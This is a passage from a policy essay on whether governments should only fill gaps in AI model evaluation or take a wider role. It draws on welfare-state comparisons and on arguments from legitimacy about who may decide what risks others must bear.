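Critics of Mazzucato object that a list of public successes leaves out the projects that failed, and officials may favour an unpromising method for political reasons. Kim's example has a similar problem. She praises governments for setting the terms on which genetically modified crops could enter the food system, rather than competing with biotechnology firms. But the EU's terms have been so strict that its farmers grow almost no such crops, and people disagree about whether that is a success. Judging how well a government has shaped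 a market requires the same comparison of real institutions that Demsetz demanded, and the comparison is harder here because nobody can observe the market that would otherwise have developed.

### Gaps that move

A public body that only fills gaps acts after it finds one, but gaps in AI evaluation can open faster than an organisation can grow. Suppose a government with no technical staff sees the need for a test like AISI's Zero Energy. If recruiting a team takes six months and building the test takes another five, the test will be ready after eleven months. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by less than that, so by then anyone might be able to download a model with the ability the test was meant to detect.

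Gaining access also takes time, because developers share unreleased models and internal records with people they have learned to trust, and a new team would have no such relationships. It would also lack the experience to notice when a low score was due only to poor testing.

Welfare policy offers a comparison. Sainsbury found that Sweden spent 0.2% of its national output on social assistance for the poor, while the other three countries in the study spent between 1.2% and 2.8%. Swedish programmes tried to prevent poverty. Only about a quarter of Sweden's spending on employment policy went to unemployment benefits, and most of the rest paid for retraining, job placement and public works. But prevention was expensive, since Sweden's total social spending was among the highest of the four.

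A residualist can answer that temporary action doesn't require temporary staff. A town keeps its fire brigade between fires without widening the brigade's duties. Similarly, a government could keep a small permanent team, hold standing contracts with universities and firms for emergencies, and set an end date for each testing programme. The end dates would address Wolf's complaint that nothing stops a failed public activity.

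The reply works, but it concedes a good deal. Evaluators stay competent by testing current models, so the permanent team would have to run some tests that private evaluators could also do. Its budget would also be hard to defend in quiet years. Wolf noticed this problem in the armed forces, which lose some of their incentive to perform well when successful deterrence makes war seem unlikely. A residualist who accepts a permanent team is close to the supporters of partnership and disagrees with them only about how large the team should be.

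### Risks that other people must bear

Suppose a developer learned from flawless private testing that releasing its new model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, an expected loss of ten lives. The same model would speed up medical research enough to save 50. Some people would release it, and others would refuse to expose strangers to that danger for the sake of a higher expected number of lives saved. Better testing cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what risks some people may impose on others.

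A developer has no authority to decide what risk is acceptable either. It would earn the profits, while many of the people at risk are not its customers and cannot vote out its directors. This argument from legitimacy applies even if the developer is careful, honest and correct about every fact. A state that makes this decision is therefore not filling a gap in private provision.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff makes a similar point about pollution. He thinks there may be very good reasons for environmental regulation, but allocating resources efficiently is not one of them. Elsewhere he distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they think, as citizens, their society should allow. Someone may happily use a cheap AI model and still vote for rules that would have delayed it.

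Slower harms raise the same question. In *The Limits of the Welfare State*, Titmuss asked who should bear the social costs of "disservices", including obsolete skills and automation. He thought it was getting harder in complex societies to identify who had caused such harms and make them pay. Even a perfect study of AI's effect on employment would show only who had lost work, and somebody would still have to decide whether those workers, the developers or taxpayers should bear the cost.

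A residualist could reply by widening the definition of a gap. Wolf, for example, counted unfair distribution among the inadequacies of markets, although most economists would not. But if every public aim that a market does not achieve counts as a gap, the residual view no longer rules anything out.

The better reply is that the residual view applies to supplying services, not to making laws about who may endanger whom. Markets and bargains depend on such laws, and even people who want a very small state expect it to make them. Someone who holds the residual view can therefore leave decisions about risk to public authorities and still ask private bodies to do the testing, just as a judge can rule on DNA evidence without running a laboratory.

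The residualist can add that public authority is not automatically legitimate. A decision made in Washington may expose people in Nairobi or London to risk, though they had no vote on it. Officials who restrict a model informally, without published reasons or a right of appeal, also have a weak claim to speak for the public. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports requiring an accountable procedure, which a government agency may lack.

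Separating the decision from the testing is harder here than it is for a judge, because in court each side can call its own expert, while a report on an unreleased model often comes from one tester with access that nobody else has. The tester also has to choose which dangers to look for, how hard to search and what score should count as alarming. Lowering that threshold stops more harmless models but lets fewer dangerous ones through, so setting it partly determines who bears the risk. An authority without the skill to examine these choices leaves part of its decision to the tester.
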